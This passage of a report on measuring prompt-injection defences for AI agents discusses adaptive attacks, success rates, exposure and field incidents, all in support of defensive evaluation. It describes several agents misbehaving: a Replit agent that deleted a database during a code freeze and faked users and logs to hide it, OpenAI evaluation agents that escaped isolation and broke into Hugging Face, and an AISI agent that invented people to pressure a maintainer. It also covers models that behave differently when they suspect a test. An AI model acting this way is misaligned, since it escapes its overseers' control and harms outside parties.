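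The meaning of the adaptive result, a drop from 4.2% to 2.6%, is less clear. Narisetty and colleagues think the text they wrote to persuade Progent's rule-writing model may have been less effective on the agent itself. If so, the drop could reflect a weak attack rather than a strong gate. They used a single template, and they say the result is consistent with gates being harder to beat but don't claim to have established this. Progent's designers had tried adaptive attacks with GPT-4o and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

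Neither of the two independent tests of Progent used a fully adaptive attacker. Narisetty and colleagues knew the defence but didn't revise their attack after failures, while the *AutoDojo* attacker revised its text but didn't know which defence it faced. A stronger test would combine knowledge of the defence with revision after failures, and would also look for harm that an attacker can do with actions the rules already allow. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next experiment.

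Some results already suggest that fixed rules alone are not enough. In a study by Aljumaily and colleagues, simulated attackers beat even a hardened gate in almost a third of campaigns. On the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the attack in *AutoDojo* also got past Progent in five of the 24 cases in which the user had left the action open.

Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL or similar designs, which would have defeated the attack in most of the selected scenarios by planning in advance. They suggest testing such designs on tasks where the plan has to depend on what the agent reads. For example, the payments agent could be asked to handle whatever the suppliers have requested this week.

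### What an adaptive test of an architecture should include

Narisetty and colleagues set out a protocol for testing designs that control an agent's actions. The attacker knows the policy and tries four approaches, which would look like this for the payments agent:

- The attacker revises emails repeatedly against the complete system, including the gate.
- The attacker tries to get hostile text labelled as trusted.
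- The attacker targets the person who approves unusual payments.
- The attacker looks for side channels that leak the company's data.

The testers record how many attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks a person for approval, and how much the defence slows it down. The approval count matters because a gate can ensure that few attacks succeed by passing every difficult decision to a human, who then becomes the easiest target.

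Only the first approach resembles the automated searches researchers have run so far. The others are expensive and hard to repeat because they require people who understand the company's procedures, though a designer with a small budget could still try them by hand. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers spend some time attacking their own defence, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses, and that they make it easy for outsiders to attack it too.

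### Why a failed attack proves little by itself

Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Their comparison of the search program with human attackers on 29 scenarios shows how often a serious search can miss a working attack. The program succeeded in 20 scenarios (69%), while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. In the nine where the program failed, a tester who relied on it would have reported no successful attack on a system that people had already broken.

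If the program finds a way through 69% of breakable systems and never breaks a sound one, then by Kaur's likelihood ratio, its failure to break a system divides the odds of a flaw by about three. That is useful evidence, but a company that started with odds of nine to one in favour of a flaw would still have odds of almost three to one. The calculation also assumes that the 69% would apply to a different kind of defence, which nobody has shown.

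Adaptive attacks vary widely in strength. *AutoDojo* reports that its own attack succeeded against DataFilter in 33.4% of cases, while the best earlier attack it tried succeeded in 5.7% with the same number of runs. A designer who had used the earlier attack could truthfully have reported a low success rate under adaptive attack. Different attackers also find different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models and got up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone.

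A bigger budget or more information doesn't always help an attacker much. Against PIGuard, *AutoDojo* succeeded in 26.0% of cases after two rounds of revision and 30.8% after twelve. When the researchers told the attacking model why each attempt had failed and gave it the filter's scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. More of its text got past the filter, but the agent was less likely to act on it. When an attack fails despite full knowledge of the defence, the reason may therefore be that the attacker used that knowledge badly.

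RETA, a defence by He and colleagues, has produced promising results but still needs outside testing. It trains the agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. To create training examples, the researchers used an attacker model that earned extra reward for finding unfamiliar kinds of attack. None of six adaptive attacks then succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates for the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%, much lower than for the older defences. But the designers chose and ran the attacks themselves, as did the designers of the image defences that were broken in 2020.

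The main claims for other new defences still rest on tests against static attacks. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) train a model to respond to text containing an injection as it would to the same text without one. In AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The threat model covers only attacks chosen independently of the defended model.

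The same comparison lists a 1.1% attack success rate for SecAlign++, the training method behind a model called MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported about 2% under static attack, and Nasr and colleagues then reached 96% with their adaptive search. RAISED uses a different training method and may resist adaptive attacks better, but its 1.0% is not evidence of that, because adaptive attackers have already defeated a method with nearly the same score.

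### Human attackers

In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 competition, participants collectively beat every challenge. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Individual skill varied a great deal. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios that the search program had tried. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

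The comparison favours the crowd in that up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and one person's success counted for the whole group, while the program had one run and no restarts. Several independent runs might well have closed part of the gap, since the results varied considerably from run to run.

With any of three defences in place, only 0.2% to 1.3% of individual submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini. Participants did find a way through, but a designer could still quote these figures as proof of a strong defence.

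Rates per submission also depend on the rules of the contest. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge, so people who had found a working attack kept submitting shorter versions of it. This may have raised the success rate, while beginners and people who submitted at random lowered it. With Spotlighting on, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 28.8% without it. Different people put different amounts of effort into the two challenges, so this difference doesn't mean that Spotlighting helped the attackers.

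In a larger public competition in 2026, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. If the attempts were spread evenly, even the most resistant model failed about a hundred times.

### Success as a function of attempts

The company can't tell from a success rate per attempt how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for an automated adaptive attack in coding tasks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

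If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)^k

This gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported figures are lower, especially for a hundred attempts.

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. The easy ones fall within the first few attempts, and further attempts go mostly to targets that resist. Suppose that 63% of the cases have a 7.5% chance of failing at each attempt and the other 37% never fail. The average for one attempt is still 4.7%, but the later figures change:

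| Attempts | Reported | Same chance in every case | 63% of cases vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The fit is very close, but we chose the two numbers to match three data points, and other explanations are possible. The attacker may have kept trying variations of the same failed idea, so that later attempts added little. Learning from failures would instead have raised the later figures.

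The three figures are just as compatible with a failure rate that levels off near 63%, at least for this attacker, as with the climb towards certainty that Narisetty and colleagues describe. A plateau wouldn't prove that the remaining cases are safe, since the people in the 2025 competition succeeded in scenarios where the search program had stopped making progress.

The designers of the payments agent should therefore report the attacker's success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts, and state for each what the attacker knew and what feedback it received. With more attempts, the attacker will probably get the model to propose more forbidden payments, but a gate of fixed rules should still stop payments to unknown accounts.

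## Why is attack success under test not a deployment metric?

An attack success rate describes what happens once a hostile email has reached the agent. A deployment metric, such as confirmed unauthorised payments per month, also depends on how many such emails arrive. The expected number of breaches is

expected breaches = N × e × s

where N is the number of tasks, *e* (the exposure) is the share of tasks in which the agent meets hostile content, and *s* is the chance that the attack then succeeds. Multiplying by the average loss per breach gives the expected loss.

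Suppose the payments agent handles one million tasks a month and *s* is 2%, a rate the designers can't rule out even though none of their 120 probes succeeded. The table's last column assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently.

| Share of tasks with hostile content | Hostile tasks per month | Expected breaches per month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
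| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | nearly 100% |

In the first row the company expects one theft every five months, and in the last row about two every three days. The probe result is the same in all three rows because the pack does not depend on how much hostile mail the company receives.

### Measuring exposure

Researchers have begun to measure exposure on public sites. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web pages for phrases typical of injections. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. This is a lower bound, since a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages.

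The share of tasks exposed to an injection depends on which pages the agent opens. An agent that opened 50 pages at random for each task would meet at least one of these injections in about 1 task in 2,500. But agents don't browse at random, and the 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Site operators wrote about 80% of the injections, and many injections in the wider dataset were meant to protect content from AI systems or to detect bots, so few would threaten a payments agent.

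Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that people can't see but agents read. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or 1 in 3.3 million items. Four of them appeared in Google's Gemini CLI project between March and August 2026. Judging by the numbers GitHub gave those four issues, users opened at most about 7,300 issues and pull requests there in that time, so at least 1 in about 1,800 contained an attack.

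The comparison is rough, because the overall average includes comments and we picked the project because it had attracted attacks. Still, the two rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. A company that estimated its exposure from the average could be wrong by more than the range of the table above.

Exposure also changes over time. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025. A company might well attract more attackers after a successful theft.

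Some laboratory studies at least report exposure and success separately. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) measures how often a research agent retrieves a page that the testers have altered and, among the runs that retrieved one, how often the planted name appears in the report. In three open-source systems, 16.7% to 23.4% of all retrieved addresses led to user-generated content. Most of this content is presumably harmless, but an outsider could try to influence that share of an agent's reading by posting.

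### Severity

A success rate counts a theft of 40 euros and a theft of 400,000 euros as one success each. Testers often have more detailed information but discard it. In *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), an attack meant to waste computing resources succeeds if a request takes more than five times the tokens or time of a harmless one. A sixfold increase therefore counts the same as a sixtyfold one. For attacks that cause unauthorised actions, the paper also reports how far the effects spread, so readers can apply a stricter threshold. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) scores the harm in each run from 0 to 10 alongside the success rate.

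Even a good severity score from a test doesn't directly measure losses. A test with a simulated bank can show that the agent sent money to a thief, but whether the company gets the money back depends on how quickly somebody notices and what the real bank does.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken an attack success rate to a survival rate in a medical trial. The trial's rate is an estimate of survival in some wider group of patients, over a stated period. An attack success rate is likewise an estimate, and it means little until the tester says what it estimates. Four things define that quantity:

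- the distribution of goals, meaning which harms attackers pursue and how often;
- the criterion for success;
- the conditions, including what the attacker knows and can spend;
- the rule of aggregation, which turns several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the results of repeated attempts are combined. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study of jailbreaks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported that its own method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older method on 31%. The study generated one answer per request for the older method. For its own, it generated 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. The two rates are not directly comparable because extra attempts raise the chance of success. If a request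 has only a 1% chance of success at each attempt, at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds 98% of the time (1 − 0.99^392).

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition without a jailbreak, sending 160 unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the model's randomness set high. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88%. The two results came from different judges, so the five-point gap isn't reliable, but much of the success credited to clever attacks may come from repeated attempts.

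The exposure formula only works if *e* and *s* use the same unit. Suppose ten attackers each send the payments agent 100 emails, and testers have found that at least one attempt succeeds in 63% of 100-attempt runs. That rate predicts that about six attackers will succeed. Multiplying it by the 1,000 emails would wrongly predict 630 breaches, because the rate applies to each set of 100 emails, not to each email.

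Attack success rates also depend on what counts as success. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, agents engaged with a malicious pop-up in 52.4% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in 17.1%. Either figure could appear in a report as "attack success". Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues found in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) that benchmarks use the term for anything from producing forbidden text to changing an external system. They suggest separating attacks that change the model's response, those that change the agent's plan or action, and those that cause a verifiable unauthorised or harmful change. A company that counts stolen payments needs the rate for verifiable changes.

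Mistakes by the judge also enter the rate. Let α be the true success probability, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. On average, the tester will observe

tα + f(1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successes, attacks on an unbeatable system will appear to succeed 2% of the time. Entering that figure in the last row of the table would predict 20 breaches a month when none would occur.

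### A hand-picked pack has no population

The 120 emails in the payments test are not a sample from any population of attacks, so the average weights each kind of attack by how many variants the designers happened to write.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 65.1% in 3,000 trials of attacks that planted instructions in industrial documents. Attacks meant to falsify data succeeded 74% to 97% of the time, depending on the task, while those meant to leak data or break the output format succeeded 61% to 71% of the time. A test set with a larger share of falsification attacks would have produced a higher overall rate against the same models.

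In the payments case, suppose half the probes are false invoices, which succeed 4% of the time, and half are forged notes from the finance director, which never succeed. The pack's average success rate is 2%. If false invoices make up 90% of the hostile emails the company receives, the rate in deployment is 3.6%, and if they make up 10%, it is 0.4%. A forecast should therefore multiply exposure, success rate and loss for each kind of attack, then add the results.

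Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing a system's weakness to different kinds of harm is reasonable if the goals come from what users ask a deployed system. If researchers made up the goals for each category, one category may have received easier ones.

### The missing link between test and use

In Kaur's formal account, Q is the distribution of test inputs, P is the distribution of inputs in use, and *h* is a function that is 1 for inputs that cause harm and 0 for all others. If no input causes harm in a test run on inputs drawn from Q, the result gives an upper bound on the average of *h* under Q, but not under P, where inputs that cause harm may be far more common. To apply the bound to P, the tester needs a linking assumption, which is a stated reason to think that P and Q are related.

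One such assumption is that no attack is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test. The average of *h* under P is then at most *k* times the average under Q. If the payments pack were a random sample with an upper bound of 2.5%, then with *k* = 10 the bound in use would be 25%. If real attackers use an attack that the test distribution never produces, there is no finite *k* and therefore no bound.

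The architecture can provide a better link between test results and deployment. Because the payments gate never reads the email, the wording in the test pack needn't resemble the wording in use. The link instead assumes that every payment in use passes through the same gate, with the same policy and a register that attackers can't change.

Kaur also measured how far test prompts are from real ones, comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, two common sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by shared words and by meaning as represented by a neural network. Test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to others in the same set, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real queries. The two test sets were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between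 them would not show that they represent what users send.

These real queries are mostly ordinary use, however, and a set of attacks should differ from them. Kaur says the test sets could be far from everyday queries and still close to what real attackers send. Finding out whether they resemble real attacks would take a large public collection of real attack traffic. Kaur doesn't know of one and would like the field to build it before enlarging its benchmarks.

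Nakibly and Babo have released every finding from their GitHub census, but it contains only 43 attacks in issues and pull requests. They searched only the HTML comments in those places, which GitHub never displays. When they replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No model carried out any after the researchers stripped the HTML comments, because stripping them removes every attack their search could find there. The test therefore did not measure how models respond to attacks in visible text.

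### How the system differs in use

The system may also differ between the test and the company's daily work. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the testers draw their samples, as well as on the model. For agents, Baek and colleagues add tool versions, permissions, memory contents and the state of the environment, any of which can change how the same model behaves with the same prompt.

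Attack success can depend heavily on a small configuration detail, such as the format in which a model receives a web page. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the injection 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its HTML code, and 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. One likely reason is that the code reveals that the text was hidden. But the longer inputs exceeded some models' limits, and about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw runs ended in errors. If the payments company replaces the program that extracts text from invoices, the attack success rate could change even though the model and the gate stay the same.

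An agent's tools and permissions tend to grow in deployment. The simulated bank may offer only single transfers, while the real one also offers standing orders. A manager who is tired of entering new suppliers by hand may let the agent write to the supplier register. An email could then get the agent to register the attacker's account first and pay it afterwards, and the gate would release the payment in line with its policy.

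Model updates can make an old result obsolete, and rerunning the same tests may not fix this. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which the developers of a new version include the test questions in its training data without the evaluators' knowledge. The new version may then score better only because it was trained on those questions. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually can't check whether this has happened.

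Tests are also much shorter than real use. *EvoRiskBench* starts every run in a fresh container and destroys it afterwards, which makes runs comparable but means nothing carries over from earlier sessions. Baek and colleagues reviewed 11 security benchmarks, ten of which tested only single agents, and list short experiments among the field's weaknesses. In a long-running payments agent, one hostile email might plant a false note in memory that misdirects ten later payments. That one successful attack would cause ten breaches, so N × e × s would underestimate the number of breaches.

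People also behave differently in deployment. Baek and colleagues warn that an approval dialog doesn't by itself give a person meaningful control, and that too many requests can overwhelm the person answering them. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 hostile emails in the table's last row lead to payments that the gate sends to a clerk. A harness might simulate a clerk who refuses all 50. If the real clerk approves 40% of them without reading, the company suffers 20 extra breaches, which doubles the total.

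### Models that recognise a test

A model may also act more cautiously when it infers that it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some of them in control of a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. The two other open-weight models in the study also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion.

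If suspicion caused the caution, a model that suspected a test in a fifth of its test episodes, but never in deployment, would have a rate of 36% under test and 39% in deployment. The error would be larger for a model that recognised most tests. But the difference between 24% and 39% only shows a correlation, and *SayDo* finds that suspicion has no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, decided that it was probably expected to go ahead, and did so.

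Other evidence is mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open-weight reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, while Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Searching a model's reasoning for suspicion may not be enough to detect awareness. In one study, training on documents that described how evaluations work made models score as safer, although they never mentioned a test.

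*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so it may not propose forbidden payments as often in deployment as it does under test, or it may propose them more often. This uncertainty matters most for architectures that use a language model as the gate. A gate of fixed rules can't recognise a test, so it responds to a scripted proposal as it would in deployment.

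### Harsh probes as an upper limit

For an agent that mainly reads public web pages, the success rate in a strong adaptive test is probably higher than the current rate in real use. The real web injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested succeeded at most 3.9% of the time on average, whereas adaptive attackers in the laboratory have beaten most published filters and prompting defences more than 90% of the time. Most of the real injections were fixed strings, and the most common template asked only for random numbers. Designers may therefore argue that their probes are harsher than anything the agent will meet, so the measured rate is a safe upper limit for real use. But Khodayari and colleagues warn that more adaptive injections may follow, and they tested only summaries, which may be easier or harder to attack than an agent's other work.

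The reply holds only if the test gives attackers at least as much knowledge, access and number of attempts as real attackers have, for every kind of attack that occurs in use, and the system in use is at least as strict as the one tested. Scripted proposals can meet this standard for a narrow property. For example, when the harness sends the payments gate an order to an unknown account, it simulates an attacker who already controls the model completely, which is the most a real email could achieve.

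A static pack of generic emails doesn't test attacks tailored to a particular agent. More than half of the GitHub attacks targeted a project's own agents for sorting issues, reviewing code or running automated checks, and about one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields. Those attackers had evidently studied their targets, unlike someone writing a generic probe. Attackers can also try again, so an upper limit on one email's success rate doesn't apply to a persistent sender.

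Attacks also don't fall on a single scale from mild to harsh. A test pack of elaborate hidden commands may look much more hostile than an ordinary invoice with one wrong digit in the account number, but filters that catch many of the commands can miss the invoice. Adding more aggressive commands to the pack wouldn't reveal this weakness.

Some unauthorised actions involve no attacker. The agent may misread a genuine invoice and pay the wrong supplier, and a deployment metric that counts unauthorised payments will include that mistake. The formula above covers only breaches caused by hostile content, so even a perfect upper limit on attack success would leave out these errors.

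To put an upper limit on expected breaches, the company needs an upper limit on exposure as well as a valid one on *s*. If at most 2% of attacks succeed and the company wants to expect no more than one theft a month, at most 50 of its million monthly tasks, or 1 in 20,000, can contain hostile content. The company can't learn from the probe pack whether its exposure is that low.

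## What does evidence from the field show?

Field evidence comes from agents doing real work, or from the places where they do it. For the payments agent, it might be a supplier's complaint about a missing payment or a month's record of the gate's decisions. It shows what happens outside a laboratory, but unlike every probe pack, it usually doesn't include a count of the attacks that failed.

| Kind of evidence | What it counts | What it leaves out |
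|---|---|---|
| Confirmed incidents | Failures that somebody noticed, traced and made public | Failures that nobody noticed, and all the work that went well |
| Operational logs | Actions that agents proposed and gates allowed or blocked | Actions that bypassed the log, and whether an allowed action did harm |
| Bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) | Flaws that somebody found and chose to report | Effort that found nothing, and any criminal use of the flaw |
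| Scans of the open web | Instructions to AI systems on pages that anyone can load | Private email, pages behind logins, and whether any agent obeyed |
| Live, supervised trials | Failures when invited attackers work on running agents | How often real attackers would come |

Operational logs come closest to a deployment metric because they record everyday work as well as failures. But no large developer seems to publish a rate of confirmed breaches for its agents. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection isn't a problem to solve once and move on from, since agents and attacks both keep evolving. A published rate would therefore need a date and a system version.

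Some companies may not have the records to calculate a deployment metric. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) checked the public documentation of 11 agent products. Six fully documented a structured log of the agent's actions, and the other five did so only in part.

### Instructions planted on the open web

A web scan counts the instructions aimed at agents, whether or not an agent ever reads them. A keyword search alone overcounts them. In the crawl that Khodayari and colleagues studied, phrases typical of injections appeared 27,860 times, but only 12,075 of those matches were real instructions to a machine. When Google searched the same public archive, most of its first matches were harmless, and many came from research papers and security articles about injection. Google used a language model to sort the candidates and people to check the results.

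The remaining injections were mostly crude. Google found pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, advertising aimed at AI assistants and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few injections were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the files on the reader's computer, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

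The injections are also repetitive, and many are old. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of their full collection. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection then. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint think shared templates suggest organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues say their own data don't show coordination. Their caution seems right, because site owners who copied a line from the same blog post would leave the same pattern.

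These scans provide little evidence about the payments company's inbox, which no public crawl includes. Even on the web, fewer than 2% of the injections in the crawl came from comments and similar posts, where an outsider writes on somebody else's site. A hostile site can also show its injection only to AI agents and send the crawler a normal page. Designers can use the scans to choose realistic texts for web probes, but they need other data to estimate their exposure to hostile email.

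Agents also read instructions that come with tools and skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a scan of 542,207 open-source components by the security vendor Ox Security. Prompt injection or hostile tool descriptions appeared in 22% of the tool servers and 26% of the agent skills that the firm had flagged. Because these percentages cover only flagged components, they don't measure how likely a company is to install one.

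A hostile file on a working computer is more direct evidence of an attack. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security, another vendor, says it found one in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes and had the name that coding agents check for instructions. It contained instructions to install malware and steal session tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before any serious damage and reproduced it on two widely used coding agents, but it couldn't determine how the file got there. A probe pack that plants instructions in files could have tested for this attack if its author had thought of that folder.

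### A warning that came too late

Outside researchers also look for flaws in products on sale. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how Salt Labs attacked Manus, an agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. The researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction. Manus told its user that the email was malicious, but the researchers concluded that the agent had been trying to follow the instruction until a security mechanism interrupted it.

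They then tried disguising the instruction. After several attempts, they wrote a harmless piece of JavaScript in an obscure notation that uses only a few characters. When the agent decoded the text, it ran the code on its server. Manus warned the user only afterwards. The flaw has since been fixed.

A pack of plainly worded injections would probably have given Manus a good score. A pack with encoded text could have exposed the flaw, but only if its oracle checked what ran on the server. An oracle that searched the agent's reply for a warning would have recorded the attack as failed. In six of the summarising runs by Khodayari and colleagues, a model also pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

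Ng and colleagues mention a more serious flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It let attackers steal data without the user clicking anything, and its severity score was 9.3 out of 10. That score rates how much harm the flaw could do and doesn't measure how many customers, if any, lost data.

Companies that run bug bounties, as Google does for its AI products, learn about flaws like these before criminals do or at about the same time. But the number of reports is hard to interpret, because it can rise when the product gets worse, when the reward goes up or when more people look for flaws. The results of public attack competitions similarly depend on who takes part.

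### Six agents in a live laboratory

*Agents of Chaos* falls between a simulated test and ordinary use. Its six agents ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with email accounts, persistent memory and a chat server. They could run any command and rewrite their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The study describes eleven cases in detail and reports at least ten significant security breaches.

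Many of the attacks were just requests from people who had no authority over the agent. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine messages. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but when a researcher asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number and bank account details included.

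Several attacks failed, including an attempt to inject instructions by broadcasting them to the agents. Agents that gave their owners' mail to strangers could still have passed a pack made up only of such broadcasts. A probe for the same failure in the payments agent would be a polite request from an unknown sender for last month's invoices.

The trial also shows why an oracle should inspect the system's state. A researcher persuaded one agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

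We can't calculate a breach rate from these results, because the study was designed to show that serious failures exist, and its attackers were invited researchers with time to spare. The study also doesn't test safety architectures, because the agents had no restrictions on their tools. A gate that released emails only to the owner would have stopped the leak of the 124 records, however urgent the request sounded.

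### Fifty-two public incidents

Ng and colleagues collected 52 publicly reported safety incidents with AI agents and language models, from March 2016 to January 2026. Their sources include research papers, news reports, vulnerability databases and security vendors' accounts. They judged that layered controls outside the model could have fully prevented 40 of the incidents and partly mitigated 11. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's game-playing system CICERO, mainly to the model's own goals.

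The researchers judged each case with hindsight, and nobody reran the incidents with the controls in place, so the survey doesn't show that a safety architecture prevents 77% of incidents. Their list of controls includes input sanitisation and output filters, and attackers who adapt have beaten many published filters. The paper also argues for controls outside the model, so it would be useful for people with no stake in that argument to repeat the coding. Ng and colleagues treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern and don't claim to have proved the cause of every incident.

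The survey may also overrepresent visible failures. A deleted database or an embarrassing chatbot makes the news, while a quiet leak may go unreported because no one notices it. The survey also doesn't count the agents in use or the tasks they completed, so it can't give an incident rate.

Field evidence shows that serious failures can happen without an attacker. In one case, a coding agent from Replit deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes. It also created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. An injection probe would not have tested for this failure, because no hostile text was involved. A gate that refused destructive commands during a freeze could have prevented it, and a scripted proposal to delete the database would have tested that gate.

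Even the cause of an incident can be disputed. News reports said that engineers at Amazon had let a coding agent try to delete and recreate part of a cloud service before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon blamed access controls that people had misconfigured. Both accounts could be accurate if the agent had permissions it shouldn't have had, and researchers counting "AI incidents" would still have to decide whether to include the case.

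### Two evaluations that reached real targets

In the summer of 2026, agents in two cybersecurity evaluations took action against outside organisations. The agents were working on hard tasks set by the evaluators, and no outsider had attacked them.

The larger incident happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents were working on tasks that required them to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they found flaws in a shared internal service, used it to reach the internet and left messages there for other agents. Some then looked for solutions on outside platforms, and in July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

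Hard tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. Many already had the answer they needed but continued the attack because they wrongly believed the scoring program would require more.

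The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a similar but smaller case in its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

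Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but the figure is almost meaningless as a rate. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none were among the 44 with the other five models. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, although agents overstepped in other runs where they had everything they needed.

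Neither incident came from ordinary use. OpenAI was running an internal research model with reduced safeguards, and AISI's set-up was more permissive than any public product. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. That may be true, but the incident can't confirm it, because OpenAI had not enabled the same level of safeguards for the evaluation.

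### Would an injection pack have posed these failures?

The trouble at OpenAI and AISI started when agents were given a legitimate task, not when they read hostile text. An agent that ignored every hostile email in a test pack could still have done what they did.

Some later steps did resemble injection. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. One of AISI's agents planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them. A pack that included messages from other agents would have covered this part of the problem, but not why the first agent left its task.

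A suitable probe would give the agent a task that it can't complete by permitted means, leave a forbidden route open, and record whether the agent takes it. For instance, the payments agent could receive an urgent order to pay a supplier who isn't in the register. Ideally, it would report the problem. If it adds the supplier to the register itself or splits the payment to avoid a check, the probe has succeeded, even though none of the emails were dishonest.

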